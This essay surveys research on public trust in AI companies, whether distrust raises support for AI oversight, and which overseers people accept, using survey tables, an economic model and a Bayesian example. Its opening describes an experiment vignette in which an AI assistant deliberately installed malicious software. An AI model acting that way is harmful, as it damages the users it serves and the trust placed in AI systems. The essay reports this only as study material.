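Psychologists use the word "spillover" when people extend a judgement about one member of a group to the rest. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues, in which an AI assistant deliberately installed malicious software, allow a rough estimate of how much of the damage spreads. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to act immorally. These are the increases caused by the bad behaviour:

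| Who misbehaved, and the wider group | Increase for the individual | Increase for the group | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant; all chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human assistant; all human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Named AI assistant; all AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Named human assistant; all humans | 2.88 | 0.10 (not significant) | 3% |

In both experiments, bad behaviour by an AI affected ratings of its group more than bad behaviour by a human did, although the difference was not statistically significant for assistants. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AIs as much alike, but they did not test this. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading the story, so the effect might fade.

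Companies may be easier to tell apart than AI systems. In the November 2018 poll reported by Fortune, 49 percent of Americans trusted Amazon with their personal information and 41 percent trusted Google, about twice as many as trusted Facebook. Young Americans already trusted both companies much more than Facebook before the scandal. Amazon and Google may also have lost some trust, since there are no earlier answers to the same question for comparison, but they clearly did not fall to Facebook's level.

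A better test comes from a Dutch survey, described in the European Values Study's *In Zuck we trust?*, that asked the same people about their trust in social media before and after the Facebook scandal. Only 15 percent trusted social media less afterwards, while 65 percent had not changed and 20 percent trusted it more. Social media had been the least trusted institution in the original survey, so some people had little trust left to lose. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large spillover of distrust from Facebook to social media in general.

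AI companies probably fall somewhere between the AIs in the experiments and the technology firms in the polls. Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic and might judge it by what they have heard about AI companies in general. Better-known brands seem to have separate reputations, since Americans' trust in Gemini rose in the year to April 2026 while their trust in xAI fell. So when one company has a scandal, the rivals likely to lose the most trust are those the public knows only as AI companies.

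## Whether distrust of companies raises support for oversight

Surveys have found mixed results on whether people who distrust AI companies are more likely to support oversight. Among Americans surveyed in 2023, those with less trust in AI companies were more supportive of slowing down AI development. In a survey of seven countries in December 2025, people with little trust in technology firms were no more likely than others to think that AI requires regulation. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked and what they controlled for.

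### Two routes from distrust to oversight

The usual account is that distrust raises support for oversight by raising perceived risk, but distrust could also raise support directly. Someone might think AI is no more dangerous than before but stop believing that the company will restrain itself. People who believe a company's promise to test its models have little reason to ask for outside inspection as well.

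If distrust raises support for oversight only by making AI seem riskier, a company could reduce the demand for rules by persuading people that its models are safe, even if they trusted the company no more than before. But if distrust raises support directly, people who consider AI fairly safe will still want oversight as long as they doubt the company's word.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* lists several studies of energy and the environment in which people with less trust in an industry wanted more regulation of it. In a 2007 study, people with less trust in industry were more supportive of rules on fossil fuel use. In a 2017 study, people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of regulating petrol supplies. These findings are compatible with both routes, because people who distrust an oil company may also worry more about the climate.

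*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes a 2010 study of trust and regulation in general, which found that people who distrust others tend to want more government regulation, even when they think the government is corrupt. A 2015 follow-up with more survey data suggested that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies. If so, distrust of companies may not be enough to make people want oversight, since they must also think the government would do better.

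### Both routes in an American survey

The best data on the two routes for AI come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old then, so the results are a baseline rather than a guide to current opinion.

The researchers measured trust in AI companies by averaging people's answers to three questions: how much they trusted the companies behind AI systems, whether the creators of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The average combines value-based trust (the profits question) with competence-based trust (the control question), so it cannot show which matters more for policy.

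Perceived risk was measured by how strongly people agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and may harm them personally, other people in the United States and future generations. The measure of support for slowing AI down combined responses to three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. The measure of support for bans combined responses to statements about smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans.

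The researchers first predicted support from three kinds of trust, while holding constant age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. Then they added perceived risk. If distrust raises support by making people see more danger, the coefficient for trust should shrink at this step, because the analysis now compares people who see equal danger. These are the standardised coefficients before and after:

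| Predictor | Slowing down, before | Slowing down, after | Bans, before | Bans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government (three questions) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

About half of the link between distrust of AI companies and support for slowing down AI disappeared when the researchers controlled for perceived risk, as expected if distrust raises support by making AI seem more dangerous. The other half remained among people who saw equal danger in AI, as expected if distrust also raises support directly.

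Distrust of the companies did not predict support for bans beyond its link to perceived risk. A plausible reason is that the two policies address different problems. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous but considers the companies reckless might want the government to slow them down, whereas a global ban on smarter-than-human AI appeals mainly to people who fear the technology regardless of who builds it.

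The table can also be used to better estimate how much distrust might raise perceived risk. For slowing down, the part of the coefficient that disappeared (0.13) should equal the link between trust and perceived risk multiplied by the link between perceived risk and support (0.49). Dividing 0.13 by 0.49 gives 0.27 as the size of the first link, and the same calculation for bans, 0.16 divided by 0.59, also gives 0.27. The raw correlation between trust in the companies and perceived risk was stronger, at −0.39, partly because people who trust the companies also tend to trust AI itself.

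If average trust in AI companies fell by half a standard deviation while the other kinds of trust stayed the same, perceived risk would rise by about 0.13 standard deviations, instead of the 0.2 that the raw correlation implies. Support for slowing AI down would rise from 4.8 to about 5.0 on the seven-point scale, a small change for a large loss of trust. These estimates assume that distrust causes the increases in perceived risk and support.

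Perceived risk predicted support much better than trust in the companies did. Demographics and exposure to AI accounted for 6 percent of the variation in support for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 20 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent. Perceived risk added almost twice as much as all three kinds of trust together, even though the researchers entered trust first, which attributed to trust any variation that both could explain. Perceived risk and the three kinds of trust contributed about equally to predicting support for slowing down.

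Support for both policies was also more strongly linked to trust in AI technologies, such as chatbots and robots, than to trust in the companies. Surveys with questions only about companies may therefore partly measure distrust of the technology.

### Why the order of causes remains open

Statisticians call perceived risk a mediator if distrust of AI companies makes people afraid and that fear makes them want rules. If the coefficient for distrust halves when perceived risk is added to the analysis, the result fits this sequence but doesn't establish it. The coefficient would shrink in the same way if fear came first and made people both distrust the companies and want rules.

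Trust in AI companies had a raw correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk, and perceived risk had a raw correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing down. If distrust affected support only by causing fear, trust and support should correlate at −0.39 × 0.60, or −0.23. The expected correlation is the same if fear caused both the distrust and the support, which makes the two sequences hard to tell apart.

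The actual correlation between trust and support for slowing down was −0.41, so something other than perceived risk must connect them, whether trust or perceived risk came first. For bans, the same calculation gives −0.39 × 0.64, or −0.25, and the actual correlation was −0.26. Perceived risk could account for almost all of that link, either because distrust raises perceived risk, which then raises support for bans, or because perceived risk causes both distrust and support for bans.

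The experiment on genetically modified food by Frewer and colleagues suggested that attitudes to a technology may come before trust, so people who already dislike AI could distrust anyone who sells it. Controlling for trust in AI technologies removes some of this general dislike from the American results. But it may also remove part of the effect of distrusting companies, since a scandal at a company could make people distrust its products.

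Another difficulty is that losing trust, becoming afraid and deciding to support a law take time, but the survey measured all three at once. *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation* (Maxwell and Cole, 2007) shows that data from a single date typically give substantially biased estimates of such sequences, even when the intermediate step carries the whole effect. The finding that about half of the link disappeared therefore does not measure how much of the effect of distrust passes through fear.

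Some of the links may also come from the questions themselves. Anyone who thinks AI could escape human control has to doubt that its creators can control all future versions. Expressing that doubt lowers the person's score for trust in the companies, although it may reflect a belief about the technology rather than about the companies.

People rated how much they agreed with each statement about risk and bans, and agreement always meant more perceived risk or more support for a ban. This is a problem because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would make the two scores rise together. Agreeing with one of the three statements about slowing down meant less support for it, so this tendency should have had less effect there. The coefficient for perceived risk was lower for slowing down (0.49) than for bans (0.59), but differences between the policies could also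 explain this.

The researchers checked for this kind of distortion by testing whether a single underlying factor could account for most of the variation in their main measures. It accounted for 37 percent, below the usual warning level of 50 percent. They call the check suggestive rather than definitive, and say the only real remedy is an independent source of data.

### Why trust in government changes sign

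In the survey, people who said they trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28) or banning advanced AI (−0.20). When the researchers held trust in companies and in AI constant, however, trust in government had a small positive coefficient, 0.09, for both policies.

Both results can be true because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI technologies (0.62). Trust in the companies and technologies is associated with less support for slowing AI down.

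The effect is large enough to reverse the sign. In this version of the analysis, trust in companies had a coefficient of −0.21 on support for slowing down, and trust in AI technologies had one of −0.38. Multiplying each by its correlation with trust in government, then adding the coefficient for trust in government itself, gives the correlation one would expect to see:

0.09 − (0.21 × 0.68) − (0.38 × 0.62) = −0.29

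This is almost exactly the observed correlation of −0.28. The same calculation for bans gives −0.21, compared with an observed −0.20.

The negative correlation means that people who trust government more are usually less supportive of slowing AI down. The positive coefficient means that among people with the same level of trust in the companies and in AI, those who trust government more are slightly more willing to let it slow AI down. The correlations suggest that support for slowing AI would rise if Americans lost trust in government, companies and AI all at once, but it might fall a little if they lost trust only in government.

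The coefficient was much larger, at 0.23, when the researchers combined this question with two others about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. Those two questions measure confidence that regulation can work, which is different from trust in the government's intentions. People who think AI rules are unenforceable have little reason to ask for them, however much they distrust the companies.

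### A survey of seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

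They then tested which characteristics predicted these answers. The table gives the difference in support, in points on the seven-point scale, between people who differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others:

| Comparison | Difference in support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI more a risk than an opportunity, against the reverse | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| High against low trust in technology firms | 0.13 | 0.08 |
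| High against low trust in government | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| High against low knowledge of AI | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| High against low education | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| High against low income | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Aged 65 or over, against 18 to 34 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Perceived risk again predicted support for regulation. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. People who trusted the firms wanted slightly more regulation, the opposite direction from the American survey, and the margin of error for this difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.29 points. At face value, this range rules out all but a trivial direct effect of distrust in raising support for regulation.

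A second version of the analysis predicted only whether people scored 5 or higher, which meant they agreed at least somewhat. People with high trust in technology firms had about 30 percent higher odds of doing so than people with low trust. That difference would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, which makes the result harder to dismiss as noise. Lundgren and Tallberg treat trust in the firms as unrelated to support, which is reasonable because the main analysis found no significant effect. But neither version suggests that distrust raises support.

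Support for regulation did not rise steadily with perceived risk. Respondents placed AI on a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and those in the middle supported regulation 0.21 points less than those who saw mainly opportunity. Some people may choose the middle of every scale, which would put them at 4 on regulation, well below the average. Others may think AI is both very risky and very promising, and this scale could not separate them from people with no opinion.

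### What people chose in the conjoint experiment

In the same survey, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of regulation people prefer. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on both the benefits and the risks. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- whether their purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
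- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally

People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. They were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They were 2.9 points less likely to choose a proposal if technology firms developed the rules, and 2.9 points more likely if it was international. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk.

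Leaving the rules to the companies lowered support for a proposal by only 2.9 points. The drop should have been larger if doubt that companies will restrain themselves were the main reason people want oversight. People with little trust in technology companies preferred government-written rules more strongly than people with high trust, who preferred them only slightly. Distrust may therefore affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules at all.

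The experiment cannot show whether distrust raises support for regulation, because people had to choose one of the two regulations in each pair. It also randomized only the features of the proposals, not people's trust or perceived risk, so comparisons between trusting and distrustful people have the same weakness as those in the American survey.

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop and manage AI. Confidence in companies did not predict support for developing AI, with coefficients of −0.02 and −0.03 on a scale from −2 to 2. This result is sometimes cited as evidence that trust does not matter for AI policy. It differed from research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, where people who trusted the responsible institutions more also supported the technology more.

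But someone can support developing AI and want strict rules for it. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Zhang and Dafoe did not plan this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The survey also predates ChatGPT by four years, so it is mainly of historical interest.

### Why the surveys disagree

When both surveys account for perceived risk, the seven-country result agrees with the American result for bans and conflicts only with the one for slowing down. Lundgren and Tallberg held perceived risk constant, so their seven-country result concerns only the direct link between trust and support. The comparable American coefficients, calculated after the researchers added perceived risk, were −0.14 for slowing down and 0.05 for bans. The seven-country result leaves open whether distrust raises support indirectly by increasing perceived risk.

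The remaining conflict may exist because nearly everyone wants AI regulation, which leaves little disagreement for trust to explain. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans favoured independent safety standards. A 2026 Johns Hopkins poll found that even frequent users of AI want rules for it.

A German survey shows how near-universal support for regulation can hide the effect of fear. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. About 90 percent wanted legal requirements for AI, and in the statistical model this answer was not measurably related to whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity. Even among people who thought the European Union's planned AI law was too strict, an estimated 73 percent wanted some legal requirements.

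Fear mattered much more to how strict people thought the law should be. An estimated 48 percent of Germans who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable thought the planned law was not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The survey did not measure trust in companies, but distrust might follow the same pattern, affecting how much regulation people want but not whether they want any.

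However, near-universal support cannot explain why the seven-country survey showed no visible effect of trust. Answers on Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.63, slightly more than the 1.56 for slowing down AI in the American survey. Answers varied enough for perceived risk, education and income to predict them, so a similar effect of trust should have been visible too.

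A better explanation is that "regulation" covers more than slowing AI down. Half of the proposals in the conjoint experiment were regulations to strengthen innovation, and on average people rated even these above the midpoint of the scale. Someone who trusts technology firms might welcome rules that settle who is liable for accidents or make customers more confident, but would probably oppose a law to slow the firms down.

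The policies also draw support from different kinds of people. In the seven-country survey, people with more education and higher incomes were much more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker among well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers than among people with none of those advantages. In the American survey, education made no difference to support for a slowdown or bans. Agreement that AI requires regulation is evidently a poor measure of how much people want to restrain the companies.

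The surveys also covered different companies. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in technology companies, a category that includes phone makers and online shops. The American researchers asked specifically about AI companies, including whether they put safety over profits. GlobeScan found that technology companies have a much better reputation than AI companies in Britain and the United States, which suggests that people distinguish between the two. A person can be confident in a phone maker and still want AI companies inspected. Asking about technology companies in general could therefore easily hide an effect of distrust in AI companies, but no survey described so far measured the same people's views of both.

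The effect of distrust may also differ between countries. The seven-country analysis allowed average support to vary by country but estimated a single effect of trust for all seven. If distrust raised support in the United States and lowered it somewhere else, the two effects could cancel out. Attitudes to firms did vary, and Brazilians even slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms. The estimates may also be imprecise, because too few people with little education took part in India, South Africa and Britain, and some respondents there were weighted to count as much as 16 or more average ones.

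Of these explanations, the difference between regulation and restraint has the most evidence, since it also accounts for the pattern by education. Researchers could separate it from the others by asking one sample in a single country about both AI companies and technology companies, and about regulating AI, slowing it down and banning parts of it. Until then, the main evidence that distrust directly raises support for oversight is the American finding about slowing down, which is modest in size and dates from 2023.

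### Equal fear and different policies in France and the United States

Slovic's comparison of nuclear power in France and the United States offers some evidence from outside AI for the direct route, in which trust affects policy without changing perceived risk. The two publics were equally worried about nuclear power, but France, where people had more trust in those responsible, came to depend on it for most of its electricity.

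The other differences between the two countries, such as how much people thought they needed nuclear power, could explain the policy even if trust had no effect. People can also accept a technology without wanting less oversight of it. A French citizen might have accepted a nearby reactor because inspectors were watching it.

Slovic's account also groups together trust in scientists, companies and officials, but in the American survey on AI, trust in companies and trust in government were linked in opposite directions to support for slowing AI down. The French may have accepted nuclear power because they trusted the companies to behave well, or because they trusted officials to make sure the companies did. Only trust in the companies would have given people a reason to want less oversight.

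## Which overseers a distrustful public accepts

Many people who distrust AI companies also have little confidence in the government that would regulate them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). These figures add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent lacked confidence in both. Even so, 66 percent of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

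Confidence in the government as a regulator depends partly on who runs it. These are the shares with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party includes people who only lean towards it:

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
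| US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains most of the reversal. Despite their low confidence in the government, 74 percent of Democrats want more regulation, compared with 61 percent of Republicans, according to Navigator Research, though Democrats also have less confidence in the companies and tend to favour regulating business anyway. Another change of president might not raise overall confidence, since Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

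### Why people might want a regulator they think is corrupt

Economists had noticed the same puzzle outside AI. Aghion, Algan and colleagues argued in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that people who expect businesses to cheat or pollute want the government to restrain them, even if they expect officials to take bribes. A corrupt official still keeps some harmful businesses out, which may be better than letting them all in.

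Their mathematical model divides people into civic and uncivic. Civic people harm nobody and have nothing to do with bribes. Anyone can start a business, and the possible earnings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. An uncivic person's business also does harm of *e* to society, which is always more than the business earns. If nobody regulates, everyone starts a business. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners, the result for society is:

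0.5 − (uncivic share × *e*)

If society regulates, every business needs an official's permission. Officials are exactly as honest as everyone else, and they cannot tell which owners are civic. Civic officials refuse everybody. Uncivic officials demand a bribe of 0.5, the amount that earns them the most. Civic owners refuse to pay it, and uncivic owners pay only if their business would earn more than 0.5. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic owner with above-average earnings meets an uncivic official. These businesses earn 0.75 on average, so the result is:

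(uncivic share)² × ½ × (0.75 − *e*)

The table shows both results when *e* is 2, a value chosen for illustration:

| Share of people who are civic | No regulation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

When more than about 73 percent of people are civic, regulation does more harm than good because it stops honest businesses. Below that share, society is better off with regulation. In the last row, every official is corrupt, yet regulation still cuts the loss by more than half because half the harmful businesses cannot afford the bribe. A complete ban on new businesses would bring the loss to zero, so people in such a society would want even more government control than they have, even though they know the government is dishonest.

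Regulation that results from low trust may also keep trust low. Where officials sell permits, people willing to bribe do better than those who are not, so parents have less reason to raise honest children.

Aghion and colleagues tested these ideas with data from up to 57 countries. Countries where more people said one can't be too careful in dealing with others required more steps to open a business, and this measure of distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries. The relationship held after they allowed for income, education and population, and distrust of companies and of civil servants showed the same pattern. It did not hold among poor countries alone, partly because some former communist countries combined high distrust with light regulation.

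Comparisons between people in the same country are more relevant to AI. People with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher than others on a ten-point scale of whether the government should take more responsibility. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was only 0.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Distrust of officials evidently did not reduce support for government responsibility, but the effect of distrusting companies was small too. The question was also as much about welfare as about regulation, since the other end of the scale was that people should do more to provide for themselves.

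In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market one, even though a planned economy gives the government more control. People who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely to say so. Aghion and colleagues treat such findings as consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation, but not as proof of it.

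Applied to AI, the theory implies that people who distrust the companies will accept government oversight even if they also distrust the government. This is consistent with the 2023 American survey on slowing AI down, in which the coefficient for trust in government was small.

But the comparison with AI is imperfect because the model assumes that every harmful business does the same amount of harm. In the model, bribes keep out the businesses that earn least. The richest AI companies can afford to build the most capable systems, which may also be the most dangerous, so a regulator that gave way to money or political pressure might stop only the least dangerous companies. Someone who expects this has good reason to want an overseer independent of both government and industry, an option the model does not include.

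### How far people trust governments to regulate AI

Americans have unusually low confidence in their government to regulate AI. A 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, found that on average 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last at 31 percent, just below Japan (32) and Hungary (33). Britain was fourth from the bottom at 39 percent, and Singapore was highest at 81.

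The American figure depends on the question. In a Pew survey the same spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Forty-three percent trusted the European Union to do it.

People may distrust a regulator because they fear it will do too much or because they fear it will do too little, and these fears lead to opposite policies. In a 50-state survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41 percent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 percent thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the government's record, 65 percent said it had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much. Most critics of the government as an AI regulator seem to think it is too weak, so giving it more power would address part of their complaint.

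### Experts to test and government to stop

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey that asked separately who should write rules for AI and who should test its safety. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer. For the rules, 54 percent of Americans chose the US government and 53 percent chose companies working together, while only 16 percent would let each company write its own. For safety tests before release, 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent each company. People seem to care most about independence when the task is checking whether a system is safe.

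Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) used a survey of 2,036 people to compare trust in different bodies to ensure that AI has proper guardrails:

| Body | Trust it a lot or some |
|---|---|
| Independent experts, including those from public-interest groups | 56% |
| Independent organisations | 54% |
| Non-profit organisations | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% |
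| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% |

The ranking deserves some caution because Fathom campaigns for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the phrase "public-interest groups" makes the experts sound attractive. The companies also did far better here than their leaders did in the Quinnipiac poll. But Navigator Research also found in October 2026 that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

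Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, found broad support for both independent review of AI systems and government power to act on the findings. Eighty-nine percent supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share supported making companies publish their safety-test results. Eighty percent wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a system found to pose a risk. Strong support was slightly lower for blocking (45 percent) than for independent review (53 percent).

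In the blocking question, somebody had already found a risk, which makes it easy to agree. The choice is harder when the government considers a model unsafe and the company does not. Verasight found that 49 percent would generally give the government the final say in such a dispute, 16 percent would leave it to the companies, and 35 percent were unsure. Fifty-three percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans favoured the government, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

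The Democratic figure is the closest match to the economists' theory. In the Pew survey four months earlier, about three-quarters of Democrats had serious doubts about the government as an AI regulator. If the two polls describe roughly the same people, at least 27 percent of Democrats have these doubts but still want the government to overrule the companies. However, Verasight offered only government and companies as answers, so some of these people might have preferred an independent body.

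People were much less decided about a particular dispute. When Anthropic and the US government were in conflict over the safety of a new model, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether it was safe. Thirty percent said the government and 14 percent said Anthropic, but 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Republicans favoured the government by 38 percent to 9, which may reflect loyalty to a Republican administration as much as distrust of Anthropic.

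Americans were also suspicious of rules the industry had proposed for itself. Forty-three percent thought these were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15 percent thought they served both aims equally. An AI company may therefore gain little trust by asking for regulation.

### Britain's preference for an independent regulator

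A poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, found that 89 percent of the British public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (reported in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*). According to TechRound, 84 percent also feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, so for them government oversight is not independent enough.

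The 89 percent does not show whether people care more about independence or enforcement, since the question combined them. In an earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, nearly nine in ten people thought it important that "the government or regulators" could halt AI products that might cause serious harm, as Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports. Support for the power to halt products was thus about as high when the question did not specify an independent body.

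Support for an independent regulator was lower when people were asked who should be responsible for AI. In the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), it was the most common choice for ensuring that people use AI safely, but only 41 percent picked it. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* reported 58 percent in 2024/25. Many of the 89 percent probably find an independent regulator acceptable without preferring it to every alternative. The Ada Lovelace Institute also has a position in this debate, and its *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) argues that companies should have to show AI is safe before they sell it.

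### Partnerships, international bodies and citizens

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) offered a wider choice to 2,000 US adults, surveyed in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research institute. When asked how important it is to have a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 percent answered 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent answered 10.

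The researchers then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose a particular institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

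Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted every institution on the list. Their statistical analysis favours the first reading, because people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a public or international body over "none of the above". Each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring went with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over that option, 12 percent higher odds for the US government, and 9 percent lower odds for private firms.

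People who cared about monitoring were not measurably more or less likely to choose a public-private partnership. Men and people with higher incomes were more likely to choose one. In Fathom's survey, only 43 percent of respondents were confident that government and technology companies could work together on AI guardrails, hardly more than trusted federal agencies alone. People may see a partnership as a sensible way to run AI systems but a poor way to oversee the companies, because the companies would be helping to oversee themselves.

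The RAND question was about who should operate powerful AI, not who should inspect it, and independent experts were not among the options. It is therefore weak evidence that people prefer multinational oversight to a domestic expert body. Other evidence of support for international oversight is positive but modest. Lundgren and Tallberg, for example, found a slight preference for international rules. Which countries are involved also matters. Across the 25 countries in the Pew data, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

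Citizens' panels are another alternative, though pollsters have mostly asked about public involvement in general. TechRound describes a survey of more than 2,000 British adults for Nesta, an innovation charity, in which 52 percent wanted the public to have a say before AI enters public services and 20 percent would leave the decision to technical specialists. Nesta also ran workshops on an AI tool that writes notes for social workers, after which 74 percent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The workshops covered only one useful tool, so they provide little evidence about whether people would let a citizens' panel judge the most powerful models.

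### Whether distrust leads to independence, stopping power or no one

Few people want AI to go without oversight. Vigers and Lall found that 97 percent of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules. The large numbers who answered "none of the above" or "not sure" seem mostly undecided about who should oversee AI. A new overseer would therefore have some chance of earning public support, but could not count on it.

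Respondents to these polls also give up nothing by approving a proposal. Verasight found that 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, a far more drastic measure than a safety review. When the question named Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it, support fell to 64 percent. Support for blocking powers might fall similarly once a particular president or agency held them. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of US voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, so many people may accept government power more readily if neither party controls it.

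Most of these polls describe a largely distrustful public without comparing its more and less trusting members, but Lundgren and Tallberg did compare them. Besides the link with distrust of companies, they found that people who trusted the government preferred government-written rules more strongly than people who did not. Trust in government therefore still matters to which overseer people prefer, even if distrust of government does not stop them from wanting oversight.

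Current evidence suggests that a distrustful public wants independent people to judge whether a model is safe and a public authority that can stop its release. The preference for independence is clearer when people choose who should run the tests. When people can choose only between government and the companies, more accept government, including many who doubt it. The citizens' board that most impressed Slovic's students had both independence and authority.

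## When people believe a company's safety claims

Most people cannot test an AI model themselves, so when a company announces that one is safe, they have to decide how much to trust the claim. Their trust depends on how likely they think the company would be to call a dangerous model safe.

Suppose a listener thinks a model is 70 percent likely to be safe. If the model is safe, the company always says so. If it is unsafe, the company still calls it safe with probability *q*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, gives the listener's belief after hearing the claim:

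0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × *q*)

Here 0.7 is the chance that the model is safe and the company says so, and 0.3 × *q* is the chance that the model is unsafe and the company calls it safe.

| Chance that the company would call an unsafe model safe (*q*) | Belief that the model is safe, after the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 72% |
| 1 | 70% |

The claim raises people's confidence by 22 percentage points when *q* is 0.2 but by only 2 when *q* is 0.9, so distrust makes even a true claim nearly useless. Repeating the claim doesn't help, because a company that would mislead people once would presumably do so again.

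A listener may doubt a company's values, thinking it would lie, or its competence, thinking its tests would miss the danger. Both doubts raise *q*, the probability that the company would call an unsafe model safe. If a company is completely honest but its tests catch only one unsafe model in ten, *q* is still 0.9. Proving its honesty would therefore do very little to make its safety claims more believable until it had better tests.

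### Why people believe alarming tests more readily

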